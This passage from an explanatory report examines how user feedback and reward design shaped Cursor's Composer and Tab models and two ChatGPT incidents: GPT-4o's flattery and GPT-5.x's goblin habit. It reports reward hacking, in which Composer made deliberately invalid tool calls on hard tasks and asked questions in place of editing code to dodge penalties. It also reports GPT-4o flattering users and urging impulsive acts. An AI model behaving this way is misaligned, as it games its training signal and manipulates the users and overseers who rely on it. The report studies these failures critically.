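Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release an updated version and gather the data for the next step. Every example therefore comes from a very recent version of the model, which avoids the worst problems of lowering the probability of answers that were already unlikely. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted ones.

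Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version to users if the tests show no serious decline. These rewards come from customers, unlike the hints described earlier for Composer 2.5, which came from the company.

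In live comparisons, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which alone could have reduced complaints. Cursor published no margins of error or numbers of users, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small changes are.

### When discarded data taught the wrong lesson

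Cursor's model Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and sometimes the call is invalid. Cursor reports that it at first discarded sessions with invalid calls, which left Composer without negative examples of them. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To see why, suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hard task. A proper attempt averages −0.6, so training makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely. A broken call gets no reward or penalty, because the session never enters the training data. Some of the probability that proper attempts lose therefore shifts to broken calls. On an easy task with an 80 per cent chance of success, a proper attempt averages 0.6 and training makes it more likely, so the habit appears mainly on hard tasks.

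Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying. Before the fix, filtering out bad data had exempted one kind of mistake from any penalty, even though such filtering may look like a neutral precaution.

A second problem was that Composer learned to ask more clarifying questions instead of editing code. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so asking a question without changing any code avoided any penalty for a bad edit. Edits became much rarer until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem, because hearts and thumbs-ups discouraged questions. Whether feedback makes a model ask too many or too few questions thus depends on how the developer scores a reply that doesn't yet answer the request.

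Jackson and Trapani's team argue that reward hacking is harder to hide when real users judge the work, because flawed work that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people trying to get something done. This is probably true of faults that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security flaw can remain in a codebase for years and would count as a success by Cursor's measure.

### What remains unpublished

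No company appears to have published the effect of one user's rating on a deployed model. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in one update of GPT-4o, but it discussed the ratings only as a whole. Meta and Cursor have also reported only the combined effects of feedback from many users.

At Meta, each heart used to train Han's predictor was one of 100,000 positive examples. The predictor's score then had a weight of at most 0.3, compared with a combined 1.0 for helpfulness and safety. A single heart is therefore very unlikely to have had a noticeable effect, unless hardly any others were given to similar replies.

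Companies have also published little about how they protect training from someone who rates hundreds of answers. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it, which protects privacy but means that any limit on ratings per person has to be applied first. Neither Anthropic's page on training nor OpenAI's pages mention such a limit. Companies may have reasons to keep such safeguards secret, since an attacker who knew the limit could work out how many accounts to open.

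One person's feedback could have much more influence on a model with fewer users. Jackson and Trapani's team are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on the reactions of the people who work there. If a firm had 20 programmers who all used the model equally, each would supply a twentieth of the feedback.

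## Two ChatGPT incidents traced to reward signals

OpenAI has twice publicly blamed a reward for a change in how ChatGPT wrote. In April 2025 the chatbot began flattering users after an update that added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. From November 2025 it mentioned goblins increasingly often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because nobody outside the company can inspect the training data or repeat the training.

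### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, the company changed the system prompt in response to what it had seen in two days of monitoring. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

Answers became more balanced once the old version was back, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery. But the rollback removed every part of the update at once, so it cannot show which part was responsible.

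OpenAI usually tests small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. The many adjustments in this update included changes to memory, to how feedback was used and to how recent the data was. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

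An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. If a single new signal makes up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer still leads:

$$0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375.$$

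If both new signals are included with a weight of a quarter each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points. The gap has moved by less than a point, but reinforcement learning magnifies small differences. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by about 43 in the first case and divides them by about 12 in the second. OpenAI has not said whether the changes to memory and data affected the reward in this way.

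OpenAI could separate the causes with an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out and comparing the results. The company called its explanation an early assessment and does not appear to have published an ablation since.

It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post OpenAI published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The later post calls them an additional reward signal in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither post describes an earlier use that would explain the difference. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the first post "relatively thin".

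### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

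If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-ups has the same bias as the reward and is unlikely to reveal the problem.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies which suggest that a company relying on user approval and standard benchmarks could miss this kind of failure. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that advice validating people's behaviour made them less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

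After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Do people's judgements reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring agreeable answers often enough to affect training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested a similar idea on three public preference datasets. They used a language model to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of a sample of 299 answers.

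The table compares the preferred answer with the alternative, in per cent of comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of the site) | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple theory that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

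None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's ratings. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest, because its votes come from ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. OpenAI's claim that user feedback sometimes favours agreement is therefore plausible, and the strength of the effect probably depends on who gives the feedback and on the topic.

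Memory was another of the changes in the update. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, so this did not test ChatGPT's memory feature. But it shows that information in the context can increase flattery without any change to the weights, which may explain some of what users saw in April 2025.

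Later writers have sometimes treated the cause as settled. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on faulty AI behaviour, attributes the incident to a feedback signal that gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction, citing only OpenAI's public statements. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets those statements similarly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by contrast, notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI and calls for testing such hypotheses.

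### Goblins in ChatGPT

As one remedy, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would let users choose from several default personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", became the main suspected cause of the second incident.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

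OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. The rise was much steeper with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and the company looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart for each personality.

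| Personality | Change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful, to "undercut pretension" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That may explain why goblins were most common with that prompt, but not why they became so much more common from one version to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

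### What the audit compared

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search the answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared the scores of answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

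That percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI's text does not give the number of datasets, but 76.2 per cent requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had no bias and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creatures only about 1 per cent of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

The comparison cannot show whether answers scored higher because of the words themselves or because the answers were playful. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. The distinction makes little difference to the spread of the habit, though, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring answer.

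### Outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward alone did not explain the goblins in other chats. The company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from chats with the prompt to chats without it.

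We would expect equal relative growth if training raised the logit for "goblin" by about the same amount in every context. Adding 1.1 to the logit of a rare word roughly triples its probability, whether it starts at one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The word would remain far more common with the Nerdy prompt, as it did in ChatGPT. OpenAI mentions no reward that penalised goblins in other contexts, so perhaps nothing in the training stopped the habit from spreading beyond that prompt.

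In ChatGPT itself, however, mentions became about 40 times as common with the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but only 1.6 times as common with the default one. These figures compare two released models, whereas the equal growth occurred during training, so later training may have reduced the habit more in some contexts than in others. The intermediate rises for Quirky and Friendly suggest that the habit spread most to similar styles, although rewards for those personalities could also have favoured playful metaphors. There is therefore better evidence that some transfer occurred than there is about how much.

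### How the habit got back into the training data

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made mentions of goblins even more likely.

Training a model on its own answers does not by itself make its habits more common. If 1 per cent of the answers mention goblins and the developer picks training examples at random, the next model should also mention them in about 1 per cent of its answers. If the selection instead keeps answers with goblins twice as often as answers without them, the rate rises to about 2 per cent after one round, 4 after two and 7.5 after three. This preference could come from the reward that trained the model, from a filter that selects its answers, or from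 both.

Fine-tuning data can also carry a habit into a new model, even after the developer has removed the reward that caused it. OpenAI found many instances of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is probably why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. In ordinary use, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

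The loop remains a hypothesis because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without those examples. The drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality does not test the hypothesis either. If two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy chats, ending those chats would remove about that share even if the weights stayed the same.

### Fixes and outside evidence

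For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the model's context. The model was never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction in full. The habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted to see the goblins.

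Some evidence from outside the company supports the observation. After the instruction became public, the operators of Chatbot Arena plotted creature words in answers from successive GPT models on their own site, where no such instruction applied, and confirmed the phenomenon. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes their post, but also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get goblins out of GPT models in simple one-question chats, with and without the Codex instructions. Both results can be right, since a word can become several times more common across millions of answers and still rarely turn up in an hour of testing.

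It is less clear how the habit began. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. If so, it began before OpenAI introduced the personalities, and the Nerdy reward amplified it. In the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter suggested that such metaphors are useful because they pack a lot of meaning into one word, as when engineers blame unexplained faults on gremlins. That might explain why the model had the metaphor available, but not why its use was concentrated in one personality.

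### How strong the two explanations are

OpenAI has better evidence about what caused the goblins than about what caused the flattery. It compared how the suspected reward scored answers with and without the creatures, and tracked the habit during training both in the condition where the reward applied and in the one where it did not. For GPT-4o, it has published no comparison of how the thumbs reward scored flattering and frank answers, and no results with different weights on that reward. Meta ran that kind of test with heart reactions, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the suspected reward in either case.

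The goblins were also much easier to study than the flattery, because a program can find every occurrence of a word. To measure flattery, someone must judge whether the model should have agreed with each user. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay about the incident, points out that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, suggests that the same training could have spread sentence structures or kinds of humour that no word search would find. Neither source shows that this happened, but if it did, OpenAI's audit, as described, would probably have missed it.

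The rewards also came from different sources. The thumbs data combined many users' reactions, whatever their reasons, whereas OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward for a particular style. Mother Jones attributes the high scores for playful answers to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not specify whether people or a model gave them. A reward designed for one purpose can evidently still favour something else.

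The goblins are also better evidence of transfer than the flattery, because the Nerdy reward applied under one prompt and its effects appeared under others. Even people who had never rated an answer could encounter the flattery in the updated GPT-4o, but this need not be transfer in the sense of the laboratory experiments described earlier. OpenAI may have used the thumbs reward to score answers to every kind of prompt, and it has not said which prompts the reward applied to.

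Desirable habits can spread in a similar way. In a later experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data about traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare to reinforcement learning. The model improved across dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's fixes have kept goblins out of its newest models' writing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* mentions a September 2026 note in which OpenAI gives side-by-side examples of less formulaic writing by GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but the paper finds few comparable measurements of the latest models.

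Neither incident shows how much one user's ratings can change a model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so if only one in a thousand had rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have received half a million ratings a week. OpenAI does not mention user ratings in its account of the goblins. The only person whose feedback clearly made a difference in that case was the safety researcher who asked colleagues to count mentions of goblins.
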